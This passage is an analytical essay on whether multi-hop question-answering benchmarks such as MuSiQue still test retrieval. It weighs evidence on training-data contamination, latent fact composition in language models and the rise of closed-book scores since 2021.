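Jiang and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on three versions of a corpus: a clean one, one with the evaluation passages added, and one with the passages, questions and answers added. On SQuAD, one of MuSiQue's sources, the models scored 9.07, 9.78 and 11.45 F1 respectively. Adding the passages alone helped a little, and including the questions and answers helped more. Both effects were smaller than the gap to OpenAI's published GPT-2 model of the same size, which scored 15.09, though its training data are not public and might include some of the same material. The benefit on SQuAD began to shrink when the corpus contained around ten copies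 of the evaluation data.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planted questions from seven other benchmarks in the training corpus between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. The planted questions had a large effect in an experiment that trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently.

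| Accuracy (%) | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The effect of contamination fades when a model trains on far more text than the rule suggests, as many current models do. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the suggested amount, its accuracy on questions planted 12 times was no longer measurably higher than on questions it had never seen. In another run, Bordt and colleagues planted all the copies early, and after enough further training even 144 copies left no measurable gain. The further training had to use new text, because a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens kept some of its advantage.

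They also saw the effect of contamination fade in OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They added four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Bordt and colleagues trace part of the fading to weight decay, a rule that shrinks the model's weights slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step *i* and λ is the strength of the decay, a change made to the weights at step *t₁* retains, at step *t₂*, the fraction

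(1 − γᵢλ) multiplied over all steps *i* from *t₁* + 1 to *t₂*.

In their tests, models forgot the planted questions even faster than this. They use the same calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the data from the first tenth of its training.

A few copies of MuSiQue early in a long training run may therefore have little effect, while copies near the end could matter a good deal. But none of the planted benchmarks was multi-hop, and the models in Bordt's study only had to assign probabilities to possible completions. A model may need to see an answer more times before it can write it out from memory.

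### Which answers are public

Trivedi and colleagues published MuSiQue's validation answers but withheld its test answers, and set up a leaderboard to score test predictions. Most researchers use the validation set instead, so most published scores come from questions whose answers anyone can download. In *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2024) tested on all 2,417 MuSiQue validation questions and all 7,405 from HotpotQA, explaining that neither dataset's test set is publicly available. The standard retrieval protocol also draws on the validation set.

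The test answers are less secret than they appear, because anyone who finds the last hop of a test question in SQuAD or another source dataset also finds the answer to the full question.

Copies of MuSiQue have also spread beyond the original release. A Hugging Face user has re-uploaded its training, validation and test files. Hugging Face's *router dataset* includes an item marked as coming from MuSiQue's validation set, along with its answer, February 7, 2018. A developer who blocks the original download page would still have to find and remove copies like these.

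This shows only that models could have trained on the validation answers. Showing that a particular model did would require searching its training corpus, and most developers keep theirs private. The planting experiments used other benchmarks, so they don't show it either. Item contamination of MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA is plausible, but the evidence here does not establish it for any particular pretrained model.

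### Do benchmarks age?

Liu and colleagues argue that benchmarks lose discriminative power as training corpora grow, because models absorb more of the questions and closed-book accuracy rises. They cite other work for this claim rather than testing it themselves. Their measurements compare three recent models and do not track closed-book accuracy over time. Accuracy could also rise because newer models have absorbed more general knowledge.

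Rising closed-book scores could come from memorized test items or from absorbed knowledge. So could the higher scores of larger models, which store more facts but also, in the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, gain more from a few copies of test items planted in the training data. New questions about familiar facts can help distinguish the two explanations, because knowledge helps a model answer them and memorized items do not.

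Liu and colleagues ran something close to this test. As a baseline for their method, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions in the style of existing ones but about different entities and facts. The models under test are very unlikely to have seen these questions in training, yet they answered many of them without any documents.

| Accuracy without documents (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
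|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original questions | 50 | 46 | 31 |
| HotpotQA, new questions | 19 | 31 | 18 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, original questions | 63 | 39 | 40 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, new questions | 39 | 42 | 35 |

Models can evidently achieve a good part of their closed-book accuracy without having seen the items. They may have scored lower on the new HotpotQA questions because they had memorized some of the originals. But GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to write questions that a model could not answer from memory, which would lower the scores even without memorization.

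In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four corpora and found that accuracy on ten benchmarks was higher when the corpus used words in proportions closer to the benchmark's. They measured this match as −Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*), where *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) is its share in the corpus. When they filtered one corpus to bring it closer to seven target benchmarks, average accuracy on those seven rose steadily, while four other benchmarks showed no such trend. A corpus whose word proportions are closer to Wikipedia's might therefore raise a MuSiQue score even if it contains none of the questions. However, the benchmarks in this study were mostly multiple choice, so it is unclear how much the effect would matter when a model has to write its own answer.

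The evidence supports absorbed knowledge better than contamination as the explanation for most of the rise in scores. Bordt and colleagues found that planted questions had the most lasting effect when the copies were spread evenly through training. Models encounter well-known facts in much the same way, since many documents repeat them in different words, whereas a benchmark question may appear only a few times. Contamination could still raise a particular model's score, especially if the dataset appeared late in its training.

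A secret set of new questions about the same Wikipedia articles would repair the benchmark if models had only memorized the original questions. But if models know the facts in those articles, they could answer many of the new questions without documents on the day the set is released.

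## Answering without documents: recalled whole or put together from facts

A correct closed-book answer shows that a model didn't need the documents for that question, but not whether it recalled the answer whole or put it together from separate facts. What the benchmark still measures depends on which of these the model did.

A model can answer the three-hop question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" without documents by combining facts it knows, going from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. It can also guess the pound because "Billy Giles" sounds British. Or it may have memorized the question together with its answer, which is item contamination.

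A model may recall part of a real answer and put the rest together from facts. A model that wrongly places Giles's death in London will carry out the remaining steps correctly and still be marked right.

A second question of the same form helps tell these cases apart. Oscar Wilde's name might also suggest the pound, but he died in Paris, so the currency used where he died is the euro. A model that guesses the currency from the person's name, or has only memorized the Giles question, will get Giles right and Wilde wrong. A model that has learned the facts and combines them will get both right.

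### Why scores start low and then climb quickly

A simple model of closed-book accuracy assumes that a language model always combines the facts it knows and never guesses. The language model's accuracy on *k*-hop questions is then *p*^*k*, where *p* is the probability that it knows a fact from memory. Trivedi and colleagues used the same formula, with a different meaning for *p*, for a model with access to the text.

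| Share of facts known | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Between the two rows, the share of known facts less than doubles, while accuracy on four-hop questions rises more than tenfold. The slope of the curve is *k* × *p*^(*k*−1). For four-hop questions, one more percentage point of known facts adds half a point of accuracy when *p* is 0.5 and almost three points when *p* is 0.9. Closed-book scores on a multi-hop benchmark can therefore stay low for years while models steadily learn the underlying facts, then rise sharply within a few model generations. A model that scores 6% closed-book on four-hop questions may already know half of the facts.

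Longer chains delay closed-book success less than one might expect. To reach 50% accuracy without documents, a model must recall 71% of the facts for two-hop questions, 79% for three-hop questions and 84% for four-hop questions.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because a model that has learned one fact about a famous person has probably learned others, and famous people tend to be linked to other famous people and places. Suppose half the questions are about well-known subjects, for which *p* is 0.9, and half are about obscure ones, for which *p* is 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but accuracy is 0.41 on two-hop questions instead of 0.25, and 0.33 on four-hop questions instead of 0.06. With knowledge clustered like this, closed-book scores start higher than the simple model predicts and rise more gradually.

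The facts in one chain also differ in difficulty. Almost any current model will know where Belfast is and what currency Northern Ireland uses, but the place of Billy Giles's death is much more obscure. If a model has a 0.3 probability of knowing where Giles died and a 0.99 probability of knowing each of the other two facts, it knows the whole chain with probability 0.29. Answering this three-hop question from memory is therefore barely harder than answering its first hop.

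### Knowing the facts without combining them

The simple model also assumes that whoever knows the facts can combine them. Press et al. (2022) tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and also asked each hop separately. When a model got both hops right, it still got the two-hop question wrong about 40% of the time, a rate they called the compositionality gap. Larger models knew more single facts, but the gap did not shrink, even at 175 billion parameters. With a gap of that size, a model that knows 90% of the facts would score about 0.49 on two-hop questions instead of 0.81.

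*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author or the capital of the country a park is in.

The gap measures failures, but the successes also need checking because some come from shortcuts. One test question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, which a model can also reach by knowing only that Johansson is American. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues used questions of this kind to study latent reasoning, in which the model answers at once and has to find the bridge entity without writing it down. They first tested models without strict controls for shortcuts, then removed questions that a model could answer from associations like the one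 between Johansson and the United States. With those questions removed, the best models combined two facts they knew about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

Invented facts offer tighter control because no model can have seen them before. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay comes from a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243 pairs, all four models recalled the single facts but did no better than chance when they had to answer the combined question immediately.

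A possible reason is the order in which a model looks things up. A standard language model processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. If it finds "Hay" in a late layer but stores the facts about Hay in an earlier one, it can no longer use the name to look them up. Balesni and colleagues point out that if this were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance. They also trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this did not change the accuracy of immediate answers. They guess that the internal form in which a model produces a name as an answer is not the form it needs to look up facts about that name.

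The models could, however, combine the invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. Llama could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it had to name the year Scala was released. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew. It scored about 20%, which was still well above chance.

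Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of their models' training. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, a friend, an enemy and a few other details, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. The models recalled up to 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of questions like "When was X's friend born?". The researchers then added training sentences that combined two facts about some of the people. With the best mixture of formats, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to 76%. It stayed at about 1% for people who had appeared only in plain biographies, and three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1% for everyone.

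These models had at most 774 million parameters. Increasing model size helps, but slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to give a person's birth year, which they could work out only through someone else born in the same year. This ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of public text. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing.

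### The largest models

The leading companies' models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on real facts that rarely appear together in texts. For example, a model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. A model that always gave the most common answer for each question type would score below 5%.

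| Correct without written steps (%) | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. For the Claude and Gemini scores, the prompts ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's scores.

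By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow still longer chains of facts. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, checking that neither used any reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model must start from a city, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and answer only with the element that has that atomic number. Each successive question describes the starting point less directly, which adds a step.

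| How the question identifies the city | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as Ulm's longest river | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the fall from 62% to 20%. The difficulty seems to come from the extra step. Astra passes its input through some of its layers more than once, and Subramani suggests that this gives it several chances to look up a stored fact, which would ease the ordering problem described above. The test is informal, with 20 to 50 attempts at each question, but the difference between the two models is large.

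### What writing out the steps adds

Most of these failures disappear when the model can write out its steps before it answers. Once it has written "Giles died in Belfast", Belfast is part of its input, and the next hop is a single-hop question about Belfast. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts scored at chance on the combined questions without written steps, but answered them with good accuracy when they wrote the steps out.

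Greenblatt's results can be compared with *p*^*k*. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts in his dataset, so the formula predicts about 99% accuracy for every chain length up to four hops. With written reasoning, the model scored 96.8% overall. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which scored 31% on two hops and 7% on three. The formula therefore describes a strong model fairly well when it writes out its steps, but greatly overestimates its accuracy when it must answer immediately.

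A closed-book test on MuSiQue that requires an immediate answer can make a model appear not to know facts it has learned. Its score can then jump when a later test allows written steps, even though the model knows nothing new. The immediate-answer test would also understate how often a RAG reader that writes out its reasoning fills gaps in the retrieved documents from memory.

### Losing a test of retrieval, losing a test of reasoning

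If a model answers the Giles question by combining facts it knows, the question no longer tests retrieval, because the model can answer correctly without documents. The question still tests reasoning to some extent, because a model that knew all three facts but could not connect them would fail. If the model guesses from the name or has memorized the item, the question tests neither retrieval nor reasoning.

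The reasoning that remains is mostly limited to following steps stated in the question. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) contrasts "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" with "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?". The answer to both is Graham Cornes. The first question, like those in HotpotQA, states the steps, and the model only has to follow them. To answer the second when the direct link is hidden, a system has to find the steps itself. MuSiQue's questions are mostly of the first kind, although the Giles question leaves the step through Northern Ireland unstated.

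Combining remembered facts is also a different skill from combining statements in a supplied text, and a model can be good at the latter but poor at the former. When Greenblatt put tables with the needed facts into the prompt and repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, without written steps. Tests that change the names in the supplied text try to measure separately how well a model combines supplied statements.

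MuSiQue breaks each question into single-hop questions, so a tester can ask a model these one at a time, without documents, and compare the answers with the model's answer to the full question. *Demystifying Deep Search* uses a similar test for search agents. When an agent has not visited a page on the reference route, the testers ask it directly for the missing fact ("Kane Cornes has brother ___?"). The MuSiQue comparison has four possible outcomes.

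| | Full question right | Full question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All hops right | The model probably combined the facts, but may have guessed or memorized the answer | The model knows the facts but failed to combine them |
| At least one hop wrong | The model probably guessed or had memorized the answer | The model probably lacks a fact it needed |

The evidence suggests that strong models allowed to write out their steps answer multi-hop questions correctly without documents mainly by combining facts. Memorization cannot explain Subramani's results, because he had just made up the questions, and guessing would achieve very little on Greenblatt's dataset. Liu and colleagues' closed-book results on newly written questions fit the same explanation, though some of those questions may have been guessable. Older and smaller models that answer immediately are much less likely to be combining facts,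 so their correct answers deserve more suspicion.

None of this settles how a model answers a particular MuSiQue question. Greenblatt chose largely unrelated facts, such as ages at death and atomic numbers. MuSiQue's facts come from Wikipedia, where one article often mentions several links of a chain. A text about Billy Giles could name both Belfast and Northern Ireland, and the experiments with invented facts show that a model does much better with two facts if it has seen them in one document. A model that has seen such a text may have learned to associate Giles directly with Northern Ireland, which would save it a hop. Lindsey et al. (2025), cited by Balesni and colleagues, traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found true two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts.

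A tester also cannot rely on the model's written steps, which do not always reflect how it reached its answer. A model that has memorized the answer "pound sterling" can still write plausible steps that include Belfast.

A single closed-book score cannot separate these possibilities either. Let *c* be the probability that a model combines the facts when it knows them all, and *g* the probability that it gets the right answer in some other way when it does not combine them. Its accuracy is then

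*c* × *p*^*k* + *g* × (1 − *c* × *p*^*k*).

A model that recalls 90% of the facts, combines them 60% of the time and never guesses scores 44% on three-hop questions. A model that recalls 70% of the facts, always combines them and gets 15% of the remaining questions right by guessing has the same score. To tell the two apart, a tester needs single-hop results and some questions, like the one about Oscar Wilde, where the obvious guess is wrong.

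## How closed-book scores have risen since release

When MuSiQue came out in 2021, a BART-large model that saw only the questions scored 4.6 F1. In May 2026, GLM-5.1, a large language model from Zhipu, scored 45.6 without any documents. Most of the other measurements come from researchers building retrieval systems who wanted to know how much a model could answer from memory.

*ReaRAG* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen validation questions. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.1 on the first 500 questions in the dataset's original order. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) used the same sample of 1,000 validation questions as HippoRAG.

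| Published | Model | MuSiQue questions | Prompt | EM | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | BART-large | Full evaluation set | Question only, after training on MuSiQue | – | 4.6 | – |
| 2025 | GLM-4-9B | 100, random | Question only | 0.0 | – | 3.5 |
| 2025 | GLM-4-32B | 100, random | Question only | 1.0 | – | 6.5 |
| 2025 | QwQ-32B | 100, random | Question only | 2.0 | – | 11.0 |
| May 2026 | GLM-5.1 | First 500 | Question only | 37.2 | 45.6 | – |
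| August 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 1,000, HippoRAG sample | Question only | 13.1 | 21.7 | – |
| August 2026 | GPT-5 | 1,000, HippoRAG sample | Question only | 25.0 | 37.6 | – |

GPT-4o rated each answer as wrong, partly correct or correct. A score of 3.5 on 100 questions suggests that partly correct answers earned half a point.

The scores in the last two rows are lower than the one above them because Kim and colleagues tested older models. GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, both before GLM-5.1.

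The newest closed-book scores are as high as those of some 2021 models that were given the text. In 2021, a model limited to one paragraph scored 32.0 F1, a model that read all twenty paragraphs in one pass scored 42.3, and the best system scored 49.7. Without any paragraphs, GPT-5 beats the one-paragraph model, while GLM-5.1 beats the single-pass model and scores about four points below the best system.

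In some comparisons with recent search systems, newer models answering from memory also score about as well as older models that can search. Kim and colleagues tested IRCoT, a method that uses each sentence of a model's reasoning as the next search query. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader and 139,416 passages to search, it scored 24.4 EM and 34.9 F1 on their 1,000 questions, slightly less than GPT-5 scored on the same questions from memory. Ming and colleagues gave GPT-4o five passages per question, chosen by a standard retriever. GPT-4o scored 50.3 F1 on their MuSiQue questions, against 45.6 for GLM-5.1 without documents. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4o scored 63.6 and GLM-5.1 scored 63.8.

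Models still score much higher when given the right documents. In October 2026, Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, gave five leading models about 45 passages per question, including all the gold passages. The models scored between 74.5 and 78.6 F1 on 300 questions from the HippoRAG sample. GPT-5's closed-book score on the full sample is about half that.

Kim and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 rewrote the search queries, it frequently drew on its own knowledge to supply bridge entities that no search had returned. They therefore kept GPT-4o-mini as the reader in their main experiments, because a stronger model's accuracy is less informative about how well the queries match the corpus.

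Models that scored low in 2025 may still have known many of the facts. GLM-4-32B scored 44.5 with the judge on Natural Questions, one of MuSiQue's sources, but only 6.5 on MuSiQue. Much of the difference comes from having to chain facts. Under the *p*^*k* formula, a model that knows each fact with probability 0.445 and always combines what it knows would score about 14% on MuSiQue's usual mix of two, three and four hops.

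### HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA

Closed-book scores have risen on the two older datasets as well.

| Closed-book F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only model, 2021 | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.7 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 55.1 | 63.8 | 45.6 |

From the first row to the last, scores rose by a similar number of points on all three datasets: 36 on HotpotQA, 37 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 41 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's increase was tenfold because its starting score was very low, partly because its builders had removed many hops that models of the time could answer without the text. It is still the hardest of the three to answer from memory, though by a much smaller ratio than in 2021.

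Scores did not rise steadily on every dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4o-mini barely beat the 2021 model. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, the 2021 model had been trained on the dataset's own questions, so it could learn to answer comparison questions by naming one of the two films or people.

Ming and colleagues split GLM-5.1's closed-book score on 2WikiMultihopQA by question type, which helps to show how much guessing contributes.

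| Question type | Example | Closed-book F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two people is older? | 81.5 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which of two films has the older director? | 68.9 |
| Inference | Who is this person's grandfather? | 64.3 |
| Compositional | Who founded the company that distributed this film? | 52.3 |

If GLM-5.1 knew the answers to a share *s* of the comparison questions and guessed at random between the two options on the rest, its score would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Its score of 81.5 would then mean it knew about 63% of the answers, and its 68.9 on bridge-comparison questions would mean about 38%. These estimates are rough because F1 also gives partial credit. GLM-5.1 also scored 52.3 on compositional questions, which are the closest in form to MuSiQue's and don't offer two options, so guessing between options cannot account for most of its success.

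Lee and colleagues also tested the three models on 100 HotpotQA questions. With the judge, GLM-4-9B scored 29.5, GLM-4-32B 40.0 and QwQ-32B 35.0. QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length before answering, was the best of the three on MuSiQue but not on HotpotQA. Long reasoning may help more on MuSiQue because its questions require longer chains of inference, though differences of this size could also be due to chance.

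Liu and colleagues report both closed-book and gold-document scores for the same models and questions, so comparing the two shows how much of the attainable score a model can get from memory.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no documents | 50 | 46 | 31 |
| HotpotQA, gold documents | 84 | 93 | 81 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, no documents | 63 | 39 | 40 |
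| 2WikiMultihopQA, gold documents | 83 | 93 | 81 |

Without documents, GPT-5 reached 60% of its gold-document score on HotpotQA and 76% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with the gold documents but depended on them more than GPT-5 did. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a retrieval system could therefore add at most about 20 points to GPT-5's no-document score and at most 54 points to Claude's.

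The 2WikiMultihopQA rows may actually describe WikiHop, an older dataset. Liu and colleagues use the name 2WikiMultihopQA in their text, but they write "WikiHop" in their tables and cite the WikiHop paper. However, one of their sample questions asks for the nationality of a band's lead singer, which fits the templates of 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Many attempts from memory against one search

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) compares memory with search in another way. Its developers let models answer each question several times without search and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. They then subtracted the accuracy of a single attempt with search. If each attempt has an independent probability *q* of being right, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

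pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

The developers ran this comparison on six benchmarks, including the three multi-hop datasets discussed here: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. On those three, repeated attempts from memory mostly beat the single search once *k* was large. They conclude that models have memorized much of what these benchmarks test, and that search sometimes hurts by retrieving distractors or outdated text.

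This comparison favours memory, because pass@*k* gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a question asks for someone's nationality, and a model that knows nothing about the person picks at random each time from twenty plausible ones. Its chance of being right at least once is 5% in one attempt, 40% in ten and 96% in 64. On a question with two options, five random guesses include the right one 97% of the time. The scorer can identify the correct attempt only by consulting the answer key, which a user would not have.

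The search side also gets only one attempt. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of attempts, or score only the model's most frequent answer. The developers suggest that reinforcement learning could train models to give in one attempt the answers they now need several attempts to find. This could make a model more consistent on facts it has partly learned, but it cannot teach the model which of twenty guessed nationalities is right for a person it has no information about.

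High pass@*k* scores show that the right answer is often among those a model samples. They are a poor guide to how often the model would give that answer if asked once, so they don't belong in the same series as the scores in the tables above.

### Do the figures form one trend?

The closed-book scores on MuSiQue come from four studies that used different scoring rules, samples, prompts and models, and some of these differences are large enough to change the apparent trend.

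The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On HotpotQA, QwQ-32B scored higher than the much smaller GLM-4-9B with the judge (35.0 against 29.5) but lower on EM (10.0 against 23.0). This is probably because a model trained to reason at length tends to answer in full sentences, which count as wrong under EM. On MuSiQue, the judge score rose from 3.5 for GLM-4-9B to 11.0 for QwQ-32B, while exact matches rose from zero to two in 100 questions. Neither the judge scores nor the EM scores can be compared directly with the 2021 score, which is in F1.

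Small samples add uncertainty. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Result | Questions | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B on MuSiQue, 11.0 with the judge | 100 | ± 6 |
| GPT-5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 63% | 70 | ± 11 |
| GLM-5.1 on MuSiQue, 37.2 EM | 500 | ± 4 |
| GPT-5 on MuSiQue, 25.0 EM | 1,000 | ± 3 |

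The margins of error for the two smaller samples are too wide to compare small differences in score. However, the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on MuSiQue is 11.9 points of EM, well above its margin of error of about 3.4 points.

GLM-5.1's margin of error holds only for a random sample, but Ming and colleagues took the first 500 questions. About half of the 2,417 validation questions have two hops, so if the released file lists those first, all 500 would be two-hop questions. Ming and colleagues give a breakdown by hops for 2WikiMultihopQA but not for MuSiQue. The HippoRAG sample is certainly mixed. By Sánchez and colleagues' counts, roughly half of its questions have two hops, a third three and a sixth four.

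Scores depend on the number of hops. With retrieval, the system of Kim and colleagues scored 64.3 F1 on two-hop questions, 55.2 on three-hop, 39.2 on four-hop and 57.2 overall. Its overall score would have been about seven points higher if the sample had contained only two-hop questions.

The effect could be larger for GLM-5.1. But even if all 500 questions had two hops and the model would have failed every longer one, it would score about 24 F1 on the HippoRAG mix, which is still five times the 2021 score and slightly above GPT-4o-mini's. The *p*^*k* formula gives a more realistic estimate. An EM of 37.2 on two-hop questions implies that the model knows about 61% of the facts, which gives 29 on the mixed sample, against 25.0 for GPT-5. The order of the file therefore affects the size of GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5, and perhaps whether it has one, but closed-book scores have risen since 2021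 either way.

BART-large scored 4.6 even though its training gave it advantages over the later models. It was trained on MuSiQue's training questions and had learned what kind of answer to give, while the later models were general-purpose systems given only the question. Any overlap between the training and validation questions would also have helped BART-large. *ChainCheck* (2026) reports more overlap than the careful split would suggest: 196 documents occur in both sets, and only 59% of validation questions share no document with the training set.

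Newer models also have more opportunity to reason. GLM-5.1 took 30 seconds per MuSiQue question without documents, compared with 27 seconds when given five retrieved passages. Ming and colleagues explain that it spends more time generating text when it has to rely on memory. Models combine facts much better when they can write out the steps, so part of the rise since 2021 probably comes from using knowledge better, not only from having more of it. Either way, MuSiQue has become a weaker test of retrieval because models can answer more of its questions without documents.

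Model size is the hardest difference to remove. BART-large is far smaller than the later models, and even the comparison of GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 sets a small, cheap model against a flagship. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2025) show how much size can matter on FRAMES, a different set of 824 questions that each require several Wikipedia articles. They tested five models from 2024 with the same judge.

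| Accuracy on FRAMES (%) | No documents | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 | – |

The two Gemini models have the same release date, yet their closed-book scores differ by 14.5 points, more than the EM gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on MuSiQue. With the gold documents, the gap between the Gemini models shrinks to 6.4 points. Model choice matters much more when the model has to answer from memory, so a chart of closed-book scores by year can rise or fall just because researchers picked larger or smaller models.

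In *ChainCheck*, published in November 2026, the reference model answered only 14 of 338 MuSiQue-derived questions (4%) without the passages, even though any reply containing the right answer counted as correct. It also answered 10 of 234 questions (4%) in a version with invented entities. Nobody can know facts about invented entities, so the few correct answers to the original questions may also be lucky guesses. Another paper from the same year reports a much higher closed-book score on MuSiQue, 37% EM. *ChainCheck* warns that its questions may not be equally hard for other models, a limit that also applies to MuSiQue's original filter.

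The strongest evidence is Kim and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, because both models answered the same 1,000 questions under the same scoring rules. GPT-5 got nearly twice as many exactly right. This shows that a stronger model can answer many more MuSiQue questions from memory, but not how much of the gain came from a year's progress and how much from model size. Ming and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effect extends to all three datasets, since they used one model and one procedure throughout. Liu and colleagues' results are too imprecise to rank models, but they are consistent with this effect. Without documents, GLM-5.1 had an EM of 44 on HotpotQA and 55 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and GPT-5 scored somewhat higher on both.

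Even allowing for all of these objections, closed-book scores have risen greatly since 2021. No plausible correction for hops, scoring or sample size brings GPT-5 or GLM-5.1 back near 4.6, and the comparison understates the rise because the 2021 model was trained on the task. The figures are not enough to calculate an annual rate of increase, fit a smooth curve or forecast the next model's score. They also stop at GLM-5.1, and companies have released considerably stronger models since.

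### What a clean series would need

A clean series would use all 2,417 validation questions, which would reduce the margin of error to about two points, and would report results separately for two, three and four hops. Every model would get the same prompt, with an instruction to end with a short answer so that wordy replies do not lower the EM score. The prompt would also have to specify whether a model may decline to answer. A model that declines scores zero on questions where one that guesses is sometimes right, so differences in how often models decline could look like differences in knowledge.

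Each model would take the test twice, once answering immediately and once writing out its steps. It would also answer each hop as a separate question, to distinguish knowledge of the facts from the ability to combine them. Finally, it would answer the full questions with the gold paragraphs provided, to show how much retrieval could improve on its closed-book score.

Testers would separate progress over time from the effect of size by comparing models of similar size from successive years, ordered by training cutoff instead of the date of the paper. They could still do much of this for past years, because the weights of many older open models remain available and a closed-book question needs only one short prompt. Closed models are harder to include because outsiders can't test them after the developer withdraws them. Testers would also use new questions built from MuSiQue's own hops, because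 a model that scored much higher on the published questions than on the new ones would probably have seen the published ones before.

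## When a benchmark stops telling retrieval systems apart

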